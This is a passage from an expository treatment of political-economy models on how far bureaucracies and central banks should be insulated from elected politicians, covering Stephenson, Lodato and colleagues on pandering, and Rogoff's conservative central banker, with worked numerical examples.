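With plain distance, the best setting is 2/3, where a president moves the department a third of the way and a Republican moves it exactly to the voter's ideal. With either measure, the voter prefers full autonomy to full political control, and prefers some, but not all, levels of partial insulation to both. With squared loss, a middle setting beats full control if it is less than twice the best level, and it beats full autonomy if it is more than twice the best level minus 1. That second threshold is 0.6 here, so s = 1/2 is worse than full autonomy.

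In Stephenson's other main example, the agency is further from the voter than most presidents. The voter wants an air-quality standard of 0.10 parts per million, the Environmental Protection Agency wants 0.02, and presidents are equally likely to want anything from 0.03 to 0.17. The average miss is 0.08 under full autonomy and 0.035 under full presidential control. If presidents move the agency three quarters of the way to their preferred standard, the average miss falls to about 0.03, or 14 percent less than under full control. Using squared loss instead of plain distance raises the best level of insulation in the Justice Department example, as Stephenson suggests it would, but lowers it slightly here, from 0.25 to 0.20.

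The best level of insulation rises when presidents' policy preferences vary more, and falls when the agency is more biased or voters change their minds more often. Suppose the voter in the Justice Department example will want either 2 or 4 percent by the time the policy takes effect. B then rises from 1 to 2, and the best insulation falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Stephenson treats emergencies and new information the same way, because they also change which policy serves voters best and so justify giving the president more influence, though not full control.

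Partial insulation helps voters most when presidents and the agency are about equally unreliable. If σ² equals B, the best setting halves the loss. If one is ten times the other, the best setting reduces the loss by only 9 percent compared with the better of the two extremes, so a designer who hands the whole task to the more reliable party gives up very little.

The formula also treats the agency's quality as fixed. Bednar (2025) argues for balancing presidential control with administrative capacity, because an agency may struggle to hire experienced people as control over it increases, which can weaken the president. If so, B is larger when insulation is low, and this strengthens the case for insulation.

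### When voters also pay for the struggle

The loss formula includes only policy, but a president who fights an agency has less time for everything else. With insulation s, a president who is a distance d from the agency moves it by (1 − s)d, which takes effort s(1 − s)d². This effort is zero under full control (s = 0), when the president can move the agency freely, and under full autonomy (s = 1), when no president tries. It is highest at s = 1/2.

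If voters bear part of this cost, the best setting therefore moves toward whichever end is nearer. Let k be the weight voters give to the cost compared with the president. Stephenson shows that the best level becomes

(s₀ − k/2) / (1 − k),

where s₀ is the best level when voters bear no cost and any result below 0 or above 1 means the nearer end. If k is 0.3, the best level rises from 0.80 to 0.93 in the Justice Department example and falls from 0.20 to 0.08 in the air-quality example. If k is a little above 0.4, full autonomy is best for the Justice Department and full presidential control for air quality.

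This is a serious weakness in the argument, since the gain from partial insulation can nearly vanish before the best level of insulation reaches either extreme. At k = 0.3, the voter's total loss in the Justice Department example is 0.98, against 1 under full autonomy. Stephenson thinks it most plausible that voters bear some of the cost but care less about it than the president does. Some voters may even prefer a distracted president, if the president would do harm elsewhere, and for them the best level of insulation moves toward one half.

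### Watching the president, or choosing a different one

Voters can also reduce σ² by following what presidents do and lobbying them, though this takes effort. Suppose that close scrutiny would reduce σ² from 4 to 1, and that B is 1. With scrutiny, the best insulation is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5, plus any loss from the effort itself. Without it, the best insulation is 0.8 and the loss is 0.8. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile only if the effort adds less than 0.3 to the loss. If it adds 0.5, voters do better with a more insulated agency and without close scrutiny, even though policy follows their wishes less closely.

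Stephenson uses this to answer the argument that giving politicians more control is good because it makes voters pay attention. At s = 0.5, if scrutinising the president costs voters 0.5, they would choose to do it because it would reduce their loss by 0.75. But their total loss would be 1.0, compared with 0.8 if the agency were more insulated.

Voters might also choose a president whose views offset the agency's. In the Justice Department example with s = 0.8, they could favour candidates who want 7 percent on average. If the winner wants 5 or 9 percent, policy is 2.6 or 3.4 percent, and the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.16. With more insulation and a more extreme president, the loss would fall further, so the best level of insulation approaches 1 without reaching it.

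Taken literally, this means that people who find the environmental regulator slightly too strict should insulate it almost completely and elect a radical opponent of environmental rules. Stephenson calls this implausible, because such a president would make bad decisions on other issues and spend a great deal of effort fighting the agency. Even with these costs, a milder version of the prediction holds. The best level of insulation is higher for voters who consider the agency's views when choosing a president than for voters who simply choose someone who agrees with them.

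### More than one president

Most policies outlast the president who made them. If an agency returns to its original position whenever a president leaves, the case for insulation is weaker over several presidencies than over one, because voters' wishes drift further from that position over time. If the voter in the Justice Department example shifts by 1 in either direction before each president, the best level of insulation falls from 0.67 with one president to 0.62 with two.

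If each president instead inherits the agency as the last one left it, insulation has a further benefit, because the agency's position at the end of the second presidency mixes its original view with both presidents' views. With s = 0.8 and voters whose views don't change, the loss is 0.8 under the first president and 0.67 under the second. Over many presidencies, the agency's original bias would fade and the loss would settle at σ²(1 − s)/(1 + s), or 0.44.

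Calabresi's claim is then partly right, since errors to the left and right offset each other within the agency, but only at a moderate level of insulation. Without insulation, each president starts afresh and policy jumps at every change of party, while too much insulation prevents any president from correcting the agency's original bias. Stephenson finds that lasting influence raises the best level of insulation when voters' views are stable or when the agency's bias is at least as large as the typical president's error. It lowers the best level when the typical president's error is larger than the agency's bias and voters' views change a lot.

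### Where the result fails

The algebra applies only if the president's and the agency's errors are unrelated. If both tend to err in the same direction, averaging them helps less. Suppose presidents in the Justice Department example want 0 or 4 percent, so that they average 2 percent, as the career staff do. Insulation then reduces the variation in policy without changing its average, so full autonomy is best. Full autonomy can also be best if presidents and agencies are both slow to respond when voters change their minds. With σ² = 4 and B = 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors is enough to make it best.

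The burden on a president of overruling an agency must also rise with the size of the change. Stephenson notes that much earlier work assumes this burden is either zero or fixed. Suppose it is fixed at 4. In the Justice Department example, the Democratic president would gain only 1 by moving policy from 2 percent to 1 percent, so he leaves it at 2. The Republican would gain 9 by moving it to 5 percent, so he does. The voter's average loss is 2.5, compared with 1 if the burden is large enough to deter both presidents. A fixed burden deters small changes but allows large ones, which is the reverse of what the voter needs. A constant burden per percentage point avoids this problem. At 4 per point, the Republican moves policy only to 3 percent, the Democrat leaves it at 2, and the voter's average loss is 0.5.

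The case for insulation doesn't depend on squared loss in either of Stephenson's main examples, but it can when presidents' errors are lopsided. Suppose nine presidents in ten want 1 more than the voter, one in ten wants 9 less, and the agency wants 3 more. Presidents are right on average, and σ² and B are both 9, so with squared loss, s = 0.5 halves the voter's average loss. With plain distance, the average loss is 1.8 under full control, and any insulation increases it. Insulation moves policy closer to what the voter wants under the rare extreme president, but with plain distance this gain is too small to make up for slightly worse policy under the others.

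Some voters may care only about the average policy over many years. Stephenson's example is law enforcement, where people might mind about long-run deterrence and long-run spending and not about the level of activity in any one year. Such voters should prefer full presidential control, because errors in opposite directions really do cancel for them. If they give weight w to policy in each period and the rest to the long-run average, their views are stable and presidents' influence is temporary, the best insulation is

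wσ² / (wσ² + B).

In the Justice Department example, this value is 0.8 when w is 1, 0.67 when w is 0.5 and 0.29 when w is 0.1. It reaches zero only when voters do not care about policy in the meantime. Few people would accept a decade of lax air-quality standards because the previous decade's were strict.

The model also places policy on a single dimension. With several issues and squared loss on each, the algebra still works if σ² and B are totals over all the issues an agency handles. But the voter is harder to identify because, as Stephenson acknowledges, majorities can then prefer one package to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, so no package represents what the majority wants.

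Voters also choose a president for a whole bundle of policies, which is one reason presidents stray from what voters want on any single issue. Berry and Gersen (2008) propose moving particular powers from the president to separate, directly elected officials, one for each power. If voters chose each official on that issue alone, σ² would probably be smaller and there would be less need for insulation. Electricity prices are lower in states with elected regulators, which suggests that separating an issue in this way can affect outcomes.

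### Limits on politicians without an agency

Voters might not need an agency to steady policy. If their views never changed, they could write 3 percent into law and have no loss. If their views do change, they could write today's preference into law and make it hard, but not impossible, for presidents to depart from it. If voters' ideal point shifts by 1 either way, then with this default B is 1, the best s is 0.8 and the loss is 0.8. With the biased Justice Department in its place, B is 2 and the loss is 1.33. The algebra supports having a default that is hard for presidents to move, but a biased agency is only one such default and not the best one. An agency is more useful when nobody can write the default down in advance, for example because a law cannot list every case that will arise. Stephenson compares presidents only with agencies, and says that some other arrangement might serve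 majorities better.

Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, study a rule that restricts politicians directly. As in Stephenson's model, the politician's bias averages zero and voters don't know it in advance. But the politician learns something that voters cannot, such as the size of a military threat, so fixing defence spending by law would leave that knowledge unused. Suppose the right level of spending is equally likely to be anywhere within 2 of its usual level, and the politician's bias is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The expected squared loss is 0.33 if the politician chooses freely and 1.33 if the law fixes spending.

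Laussel and Long prove that the best rule has both a cap and a floor. In this example, the politician may choose any policy within 1.5 of the usual level, and the loss falls to 0.26. The cap follows the same rule as the best ceiling on a biased agency. The length of the permitted range (3) is the full spread of possible right policies (4) minus half the spread of possible biases (1). The best range is therefore wider when circumstances are less certain and narrower when the politician's views are less certain. Politicians should have complete discretion only if voters know that they have no bias.

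A cap stops only extreme policies. In a normal year, when the usual policy is the right one, a politician with the largest possible bias can still spend 1 more than voters want, and a successor can spend 1 less. Partial insulation reduces swings of this size too, but it also slows down politicians who are responding correctly to events.

Laussel and Long point to a 2009 amendment to the German constitution that limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, with exceptions for emergencies. They also cite the upper limits that members of the World Trade Organization accept on their own tariffs. These limits average about 10 percent, while the tariffs average less than 4 percent, so governments have plenty of room to raise them. The model assumes that politicians don't care about re-election and that rules are exact, although courts often have to interpret constitutional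 limits.

A third way to limit swings is to require the other party's consent. *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) uses the term "political risk" for changes in policy that depend only on which faction is in power, and compares two arrangements. In the first, the ruling faction's executive chooses alone from a permitted range. In the second, the ruling faction has a few fixed options and needs the other faction's agreement to do anything else. Any agreement lies between what the two factions want, so policy can respond to a big shock without swinging to one side.

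Dovis and colleagues find that bargaining is better if the factions are far apart and politicians as a group are not very biased compared with society. If politicians share a large bias, both factions will agree to a policy that society doesn't want, so a narrow mandate for an executive agency works better. Redistribution fits the case for bargaining. Transfer programmes in the United States change little in ordinary recessions, but both parties often agree to expand them after large shocks such as those of 2008 and 2020. Narrow mandates are vulnerable if politicians' bias is simply a difference in taste, because both factions will want to renegotiate the mandate later.

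### Evidence on insulation and variation

Advocates of presidential control could accept the formula and reply that σ² is tiny compared with B, so the best insulation is close to zero. Stephenson doubts this because research on American politics finds that presidents of both parties differ substantially from the median voter, that voters' views change gradually, and that most agencies look fairly moderate in surveys of experts. He does not regard these findings as conclusive, and the evidence on agencies is the weakest. Clinton and colleagues (2012) note that there is very little systematic information about which agencies are liberal and which are conservative. Without that information, nobody can calculate B for a real agency.

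A direct test would compare how much policy changes in more and less insulated agencies when the presidency changes hands. The closest available study, *Agency Structure and the Distribution of Federal Spending* (Anderson and Potoski 2016), measures a different kind of variation: how far the number of awards to each congressional district scatters around the number predicted from the district's politics and population. It counts new grants, loans and similar awards from 68 federal agencies between 1983 and 2002. It scores each agency's independence on features such as whether a commission runs it, whether its head serves a fixed term and how many of its managers are political appointees.

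Awards from more independent agencies were more scattered. An increase of one standard deviation in independence raised the standard deviation of awards around the prediction from 69 to 103. The scatter is mainly across districts, so it is not evidence that insulation makes policy swing more from one president to the next. Anderson and Potoski note that it could reflect either expertise or officials' own preferences. A scientific agency that funds the best laboratories regardless of district would scatter its grants widely.

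The finding still matters for the formula, which assumes that an agency left alone always does the same thing. If an agency's views vary at random, Stephenson adds their variance to B. If the Justice Department's preferred share had a variance of 3, B would rise from 1 to 4 and the best level of insulation would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

The features that make up the independence score are related to scatter in different ways. Agencies had more scatter if Congress or the president had created them outside existing departments, if the law restricted who could lead them, or if they were further from the president in the hierarchy. Commissions, fixed terms and longer terms were associated with less scatter, which Anderson and Potoski suggest may be because leadership changes less often. These three features are the most likely to steady an agency from one president to the next, so this evidence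 fits Stephenson's argument better than the overall score does. The main result is also weaker in a stricter analysis that compares each agency's awards to the same district over time, where the estimated effect on scatter is only about twice its standard error.

Insulation should also make agencies less responsive to politicians, but studies disagree on whether it does. Anderson and Potoski found that independent agencies responded to politicians' circumstances, such as a close election, about as much as other agencies did. Politicians' influence may therefore depend less on an agency's formal structure than the theory suggests. But when they measured independence only by the number of political appointees, they found more signs that less independent agencies were more responsive. Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, also find that the extent to which politicians fill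 an agency's top posts affects how much its spending responds to politics. Hudak (2011), in *Aiding and Abetting the President*, uses data on all federal grants from 1996 to 2008 to examine whether presidents use agencies as campaign resources. Anderson and Potoski contrast their own result with Hudak's later book.

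## Bureaucratic influence and politicians' incentive to pander

In Stephenson's model, presidents want the same policies however insulated the bureaucracy is. Real politicians may propose different policies when officials have more power, especially if they want to be re-elected. *The Unelected Hand?*, by Lodato and colleagues, centers on this possibility. When bureaucratic influence, λ, changes what politicians propose or whom voters re-elect, an intermediate λ can serve voters better than either extreme.

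### A policy that looks like corruption

The model has two periods with an election between them. The players are a politician, a bureaucrat and a voter who represents the majority. In each period the government must choose policy x or policy y. Policy x is right for the voter with probability ρ, and y is right otherwise. The politician and the bureaucrat know which is right, but the voter does not.

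Special interests always want y. Lodato and colleagues' examples are lower corporate taxes, tax cuts for people with high incomes and pay rises for unionised workers. Such policies are usually unpopular but sometimes right. A good politician or bureaucrat wants whichever policy is right, while a bad one always wants y because it brings a private gain, such as a reward from an interest group. This gain varies in size, and only the person who would receive it knows how large it is. The politician is good with probability π and the bureaucrat with probability q, and neither knows whether the other is good.

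In each period the politician proposes a policy, and the bureaucrat sees it and then makes a proposal. If they agree, their choice becomes policy. If they disagree, the bureaucrat's choice becomes policy with probability λ and the politician's with probability 1 − λ. After the first period the voter sees the policy but not the proposals, and either keeps the politician or replaces them with a newcomer, who is good with probability π. The bureaucrat stays for both periods. Politicians also receive office rents E in each period they hold office.

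No election follows the second period, so good politicians then propose the right policy and bad ones propose y. The voter therefore wants a good politician for the second term. Bad politicians have more reason than good ones to choose y in the first period, so the voter treats x as a sign of a good politician and re-elects the incumbent only after x.

When y is right, for example when a corporate tax cut would help the country, a good politician who proposes it will probably lose office to a newcomer who may be bad. Proposing x instead means accepting a wrong policy now but winning another term. In Maskin and Tirole's model, politicians pander by choosing what voters believe is right. Here, voters may distrust a politician who chooses y even when they think y is more likely to be right than x.

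### When the bureaucrat objects

Suppose good politicians pander by always proposing x in the first period, and the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. The bureaucrat then behaves as follows.

| Right policy | Politician proposes | Good bureaucrat proposes | Bad bureaucrat proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | x | y |
| x | y | x | usually y |
| y | x | y | y |
| y | y | y | usually y |

Both kinds of bureaucrat oppose pandering. The good bureaucrat wants the right policy, while the bad one wants the private gain and is also happy when a politician who is probably good loses office.

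When good politicians pander, only a bad politician proposes y, and a bad bureaucrat will sometimes give up the gain from y to keep that politician in office. If the politician is replaced, the bureaucrat loses next period's gain when the successor is good, x is then right, and the successor prevails. With π = 0.5, ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. If next period's gain averages 1, the bureaucrat will push for x whenever today's gain from y is below 0.15.

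A good bureaucrat's corrections improve policy but can mislead the voter. When the bureaucrat changes a bad politician's y to x, the bad politician wins re-election. When the bureaucrat changes a pandering politician's x to y, a good politician may lose office.

A good bureaucrat might therefore go along with pandering. Suppose half of bad politicians propose x. A politician who proposes x is then good with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a newcomer. This difference of 1/6 affects the next policy only if x is right then (probability 0.6) and the politician prevails (probability 0.5), so keeping the politician lowers the chance of a wrong policy next time by 1/6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.05. The bureaucrat will accept a wrong x today in exchange only if wrongly choosing y is more than 20 times as harmful as wrongly choosing x.

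If good politicians do not pander, a good bureaucrat may even pander for them. When a politician rightly proposes y, the bureaucrat can push for x so that the voter keeps the politician. Lodato and colleagues call this a subversive bureaucracy, and it too requires x-type mistakes to matter much less than y-type ones. In the version published in *The Journal of Law, Economics, & Organization* in March 2026, they write that good bureaucrats may support, oppose or force pandering.

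### What a second term is worth

Suppose a wrong policy does harm of 1 and nobody discounts the future. A good politician who proposes x when y is right, and prevails, shares the voter's loss of 1 but gains E and a better chance of good policy next period.

That better chance depends on three things. A newcomer would do worse only if the newcomer is bad (probability 1 − π) and x is right next time (probability ρ). The politician must also be able to prevail over the bureaucrat (probability 1 − λ). If the bureaucrat is good, a bad newcomer does harm only by prevailing. If the bureaucrat is bad, a good incumbent does better than a bad newcomer only by prevailing. The product is the same in both cases, so q drops out. A good politician panders if

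E + ρ(1 − π)(1 − λ) ≥ 1.

A higher λ reduces the left-hand side, because a politician with less control over policy has less to gain from staying. Pandering therefore stops when

λ > 1 − (1 − E) / (ρ(1 − π)).

Suppose ρ = 0.6, π = 0.5 and E = 0.85. Then ρ(1 − π) is 0.3, and a second term is worth 0.85 + 0.3(1 − λ) to a good politician. This is 1.15 if λ is 0, 1 if λ is 0.5 and 0.925 if λ is 0.75. A good politician panders if λ is 0.5 or less and proposes the right policy if λ is higher.

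The bureaucrat's power to block the politician in the first period does not affect this choice. A bureaucrat who changes x to y saves the politician from a bad policy but also makes the politician lose the election, so the policy loss from pandering and the electoral gain from it shrink in the same proportion. Bureaucratic influence deters pandering only by making the second term less valuable to the politician.

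If the two mistakes are not equally harmful, the politician compares the harm from wrongly choosing x with the discounted value of E plus ρ(1 − π)(1 − λ) times the harm from wrongly choosing y. When wrongly choosing y is harmful enough, a good politician may pander to keep a bad successor out of office, even if holding office is unpleasant (E is negative).

### How much office must be worth

λ can stop pandering only if office rents fall within a certain range. In the example, a politician with E below 0.7 does not pander even if λ is 0, because a second term is worth less than 0.7 + 0.3. A politician with E of 1 or more panders at every λ below 1.

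| Office rents E | Good politicians stop pandering when λ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | They never pander |
| 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 or more | They always pander |

The width of this range is ρ(1 − π), so it is largest when most politicians are bad and x is usually right. If nine politicians in ten were good, the range would run only from 0.94 to 1. Politicians would know that their successors were probably good, so they would have little policy reason to stay in office, and λ would have little effect.

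When E is 1, another term is worth as much to the politician as avoiding one period of wrong policy. Many career politicians probably value office more than that, at least on minor issues. In the model, no level of shared power stops them from pandering. Bureaucratic influence should work better on high-stakes decisions, where a mistake matters a lot to a politician who cares about policy.

### The jump in welfare

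Once pandering stops, voters must also still have a reason to re-elect politicians who propose x. Good politicians then propose x only when it is right, which in the example is 60 percent of the time. If bad politicians propose x more often than that, proposing x becomes a sign of a bad politician, and voters should no longer re-elect those who do so. Lodato and colleagues state this requirement in their appendix.

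The paper's figures assume that bad officials' private gains are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Under this assumption, the example does not meet the requirement. A second term is worth up to 1.85 to a bad politician, and about 86 percent of bad politicians would propose x to get it. The requirement is easier to meet if x is nearly always right or if bad politicians face larger temptations early on.

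Suppose the politician's first-period gains are spread between 0 and 4, while the average gain in the second period is still 1. Suppose also that q is 0.4, so bureaucrats are less likely to be good than politicians. The voter gets 1 for each right policy, so at most 2 over the two periods. The paper's formulas then give these results.

| λ | Chance that a good politician wins re-election | Chance that a bad one does | Chance of a good politician in the second term | Voter's welfare |
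|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Just below 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.28 |

Welfare falls as λ rises towards 0.5, jumps by 0.085 when pandering stops, and then falls again. Welfare is highest when λ is just above 0.5, where voters do better than under full political control or full agency autonomy.

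At the threshold, a good politician is indifferent between pandering and proposing the right policy. The politician wants what the voter wants, plus E, so the voter's net gain from the right choice must equal E, or 0.85. This gain arises when the politician is good (probability 0.5), y is right (0.4) and the politician prevails (0.5). That happens one time in ten, so the jump is 0.085.

Lodato and colleagues find the same pattern in a numerical case where E = 0.85 and bureaucrats are more likely than politicians to be bad. Before the jump, influence helps voters in their case but hurts them in the table. After the jump, it hurts voters in both. In another of their cases, welfare rises with influence on both sides of the jump, so full autonomy is best.

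A constitution-writer would have to know E fairly precisely to use this result. Suppose the writer expects E to be 0.85 and sets λ at 0.51. If E turns out to be 0.9, the threshold is 0.67, so politicians keep pandering and voters are worse off than under full political control. Setting λ too high harms voters less than setting it too low, because welfare declines gradually above the threshold but drops suddenly below it.

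### Comparing the two ends

An intermediate λ can also be optimal when no λ below 1 stops pandering. *Political Pandering and Bureaucratic Influence* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari 2024), the paper's first version, considers only such cases. Its numerical examples set E to 1 and let private gains range from 0 to 2.

Under full political control, every politician then proposes x in the first period. Good politicians pander, and bad ones do the same because a second term is worth 2 to them, as much as the largest possible gain today. Policy is right with probability ρ. Voters learn nothing and keep whoever is in office. In the second period a good politician is always right and a bad one is right with probability 1 − ρ. Total welfare is

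1 + πρ.

Under full autonomy, a good bureaucrat is right in both periods and a bad one is right with probability 1 − ρ in each, so welfare is

2[1 − ρ(1 − q)].

With ρ = 0.6 and π = 0.5, welfare is 1.3 under full political control and 0.8 + 1.2q under full autonomy. These are equal when q is 0.417. If q is 0.45, voters do better with bureaucrats, even though politicians are more likely to be good, because good politicians waste the first term pandering.

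In general, the two ends are equal when

q = 1 + π/2 − 1/(2ρ).

Whether voters prefer bureaucrats depends heavily on ρ, because pandering does little harm when x is usually right. If ρ is 0.95 and only one politician in ten is good, voters prefer bureaucrats only when q exceeds 0.52. If ρ is 0.3 and π is 0.5, voters prefer even bureaucrats who are certain to be bad, with an expected payoff of 1.4 against 1.15 from politicians. Those bureaucrats always choose y, which is right 70 percent of the time, while politicians choose x in the first period. Lodato and colleagues write that voters do better with a powerless bureaucracy when bureaucrats are certainly bad, but with these assumptions their formulas imply this only if ρ(2 + π) exceeds 1.

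### A very small gain when the ends tie

Lodato and colleagues find that a middle value of λ can be best when voters are almost indifferent between its two extremes. In their example, π = ρ = 0.5 and q is close to 0.25. When q is exactly 0.25, welfare is 1.25 at both extremes and peaks at about 1.251 when λ is around one third.

Bureaucrats with some influence correct some of the pandering, but they also make policy a less reliable guide to what the politician is like. At low values of λ, the first effect is slightly larger than the second. The gain is less than 0.1 percent and exists only if q is between about 0.242 and 0.252. Outside that range, one of the extreme values of λ is best.

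Equal welfare at both ends of the range of λ does not guarantee even this much. With ρ = 0.6, π = 0.5 and q = 0.417, welfare is 1.3 at both ends, 1.3004 at λ = 0.15, 1.2992 at λ = 0.5 and 1.2985 at λ = 0.75. Changing λ barely affects the voter's welfare, and most middle values are slightly worse than either end.

The jump from stopping pandering is therefore the stronger argument for shared power in this model. In the example with E = 0.85, the best intermediate level of bureaucratic influence improves on the better of the two extremes by about 3 percent.

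### When a middle setting is worse

With E fixed at 1, welfare can change with λ in several ways. The table gives the values Lodato and colleagues use in their graphs, with welfare calculated from their formulas.

| Chance of a good politician π | Chance of a good bureaucrat q | Chance that x is right ρ | Welfare at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.250 | 1.251 | 1.250 |
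| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.450 | 1.325 | 1.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.450 | 1.526 | 1.600 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.903 | 1.901 | 1.905 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.095 | 1.027 | 1.050 |

When politicians are usually good and ρ is 0.5, more bureaucratic influence steadily hurts voters if q is 0.2 and steadily helps them if q is 0.6. When q is 0.6, voters want bureaucrats to have full control even though politicians are more likely to be good. Half of all first-period decisions call for y, so pandering does voters a lot of harm.

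If everyone is good with probability 0.95, welfare rises slightly at very low values of λ, falls to its lowest point near the middle and is highest at λ = 1, but the differences are again tiny.

The last row has the largest loss from sharing power. Bureaucrats are five times as likely as politicians to be good, but full political control (λ = 0) is best and λ = 0.5 is worse than either extreme. At λ = 0, every bad politician proposes x to win re-election, and x is nearly always right. At λ = 0.5, a second term is worth less to bad politicians because a good bureaucrat may stop them from collecting their gain, so about 12 percent of them propose y in the first period to collect it then. At λ = 1, their proposals make no difference.

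Good politicians also lose out at middle values of λ when the bureaucrat is bad. They have to win the first dispute to keep their job and the second to do any good afterward. At λ = 0.5, the chance of winning both is one in four.

These results assume that the two mistakes are equally harmful. Lodato and colleagues also study an extreme case in which wrongly choosing y is 500 times as harmful as wrongly choosing x, so good bureaucrats go along with pandering at middle values of λ. With q = 0.6 and π = ρ = 0.4, welfare falls from about 281 to 241 as λ rises from 0 to 1. With q = 0.6, π = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, welfare is about 523 at λ = 0 and 570 at λ = 1, and lower than both in between. Shared power does not give the highest welfare in either example, even though good bureaucrats tolerate pandering to keep good politicians in office.

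### Who wins re-election

Elections can help voters by making politicians behave better or by removing bad ones. Many political scientists expect bureaucratic influence to weaken both effects because voters cannot tell who is responsible for a policy. Martin and Raffler present evidence that it does reduce accountability. Lodato and colleagues argue that it can instead improve accountability by stopping good politicians from pandering.

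In the example with E = 0.85, the improvement comes entirely from politicians' behaviour, which gives voters better policy in the first term. But voters lose some of their ability to pick good politicians for the second term. The chance of having one falls from 0.63 at λ = 0 to 0.50 at λ = 1. Part of this fall is a drop from 0.57 to 0.52 at the point where pandering stops, because good politicians who rightly choose y then lose office.

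Influence can also improve the selection of politicians. If E is 1 and λ is 0, good and bad politicians all propose x, so voters cannot tell them apart. With π = ρ = 0.5 and q = 0.25, half of second-term politicians are good. Raising λ to one third makes bad politicians slightly less willing to wait for a second term, so a few of them reveal themselves by choosing y, and the share of good politicians in the second term rises to 50.3 percent. Lodato and colleagues graph effects in both directions and conclude that the overall effect on selection is ambiguous.

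### If voters could see who proposed what

These results depend on voters not seeing the proposals. Lodato and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that politicians and officials blame each other for failures and claim credit for successes, so voters have little reason to believe either side's account.

If voters could see the politician's proposal and judged the politician by that alone, more influence could encourage pandering. A politician who proposed x when y was right would win re-election even if the bureaucrat then changed the policy to y. The harm from pandering would occur only when the politician prevailed, so a good politician would pander if

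E + ρ(1 − π)(1 − λ) ≥ 1 − λ.

With E = 0.5, ρ = 0.6 and π = 0.5, a politician with full control would not pander, because the gain from pandering (0.8) is less than the loss (1). At λ = 0.5 the politician would pander, because the gain (0.65) is more than the loss (0.5). The politician gets the credit for the popular proposal and relies on the bureaucrat to prevent some of the damage.

Courts can have a similar effect. Justin Fox and Matthew Stephenson's 2011 article *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing* examines how courts that can strike down policies affect leaders who choose policies to look competent. Judicial review can make posturing worse by protecting leaders from the consequences of bad decisions. It can also deter posturing, because a ruling against a leader can signal to voters that the policy was a mistake.

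A numerical example illustrates the two effects. Suppose the leader loses 1 from a bad policy, looking competent is worth 0.6, and a court strikes down half of all bad policies. Without the court, the leader does not posture, because the loss exceeds the gain. With the court, the expected loss falls to 0.5, so the leader postures if voters still give the leader credit after an adverse ruling. Now suppose looking competent is worth 1.2, so the leader would posture without the court, and an adverse ruling removes this gain and causes a further loss of 0.4 in votes. With the court, the expected gain is (0.5 × 1.2) − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4, which is less than the expected loss of 0.5, so the leader does not posture.

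When a bureaucrat quietly corrects a politician's policy, voters see only the final policy, whereas a court's ruling is public. The politician therefore can't claim credit for the original proposal or be embarrassed by a public defeat. This rules out the rescue effect, but it also means that a good bureaucrat cannot warn voters about a bad politician, and helps that politician win by changing y to x.

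### Where influence comes from

Lodato and colleagues take λ as given and compare their exercise to that of a social planner who can change institutions and watch how politicians respond. They mention that the politician and the bureaucrat could instead compete for influence, but do not model this.

In practice, politicians have some control over λ, for instance through appointments, and they may not want the level that is best for voters. In the example with E = 0.85, a good politician who expects to run for re-election benefits from a lower λ, because it makes a second term more valuable. A bad politician also benefits, because a good bureaucrat is then less likely to block y. If either can lower λ below 0.5 after taking office, good politicians will pander again. The result therefore requires officials to have some protection that an incumbent cannot easily remove.

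Lodato and colleagues prove the condition for pandering in general, but not the welfare results. They found the formula for voters' welfare too complex to analyse directly, so they drew graphs for particular values of π, q, ρ and E. The graphs show that a middle value of λ can be best, but not how often it is. They also do not link any of these values to a real government, where both the private value of office and the bureaucrat's chance of winning a dispute are hard to measure.

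## Partial independence for central banks

In Lodato and colleagues' model, politicians pander because they want to stay in office. Monetary policy gives a reason to limit politicians' power that doesn't depend on elections. A government that wants exactly what voters want can still produce too much inflation if it sets interest rates itself.

### Why a promise of low inflation fails

Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more and output rises. A government that has promised low inflation therefore gains by breaking its promise once wages are set. But people foresee this and expect higher inflation from the start, so inflation is higher but output isn't. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. Economists call it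 time inconsistency, because the best plan is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

Suppose that output, as a percentage above or below its normal level, equals inflation minus expected inflation. Society wants zero inflation and output 1 percent above normal, because taxes and other obstacles keep normal output too low. Its loss is

inflation² + (output − 1)².

If people expect zero inflation and get it, the loss is 1. The government can then halve the loss by choosing inflation of 0.5, which raises output by 0.5. People who foresee this expect 0.5, and the government's best choice becomes 0.75. Expectations settle only at 1, where the government gains nothing by raising inflation further. Output is then back at its normal level and the loss is 2, twice what it would be if the government could commit to zero inflation.

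### A banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. People would then expect less inflation. But such a banker does too little to protect jobs when a shock such as a jump in oil prices hits the economy.

To include such events, let

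output = inflation − expected inflation + shock,

where the shock averages zero and has variance V. Let k be the gap between the output society wants and normal output. Society's loss is inflation² + (output − k)², and the banker's is inflation² + w(output − k)². A banker with w = 1 has society's own preferences, and one with w = 0 cares only about inflation. After seeing the shock, the banker chooses

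inflation = w/(1 + w) × (expected inflation + k − shock).

People expect the average of this, which works out at wk. Putting that back in gives

inflation = wk − w/(1 + w) × shock

output = shock/(1 + w).

Average output is the same under every banker. A higher w only raises average inflation and steadies output. Society's expected loss is

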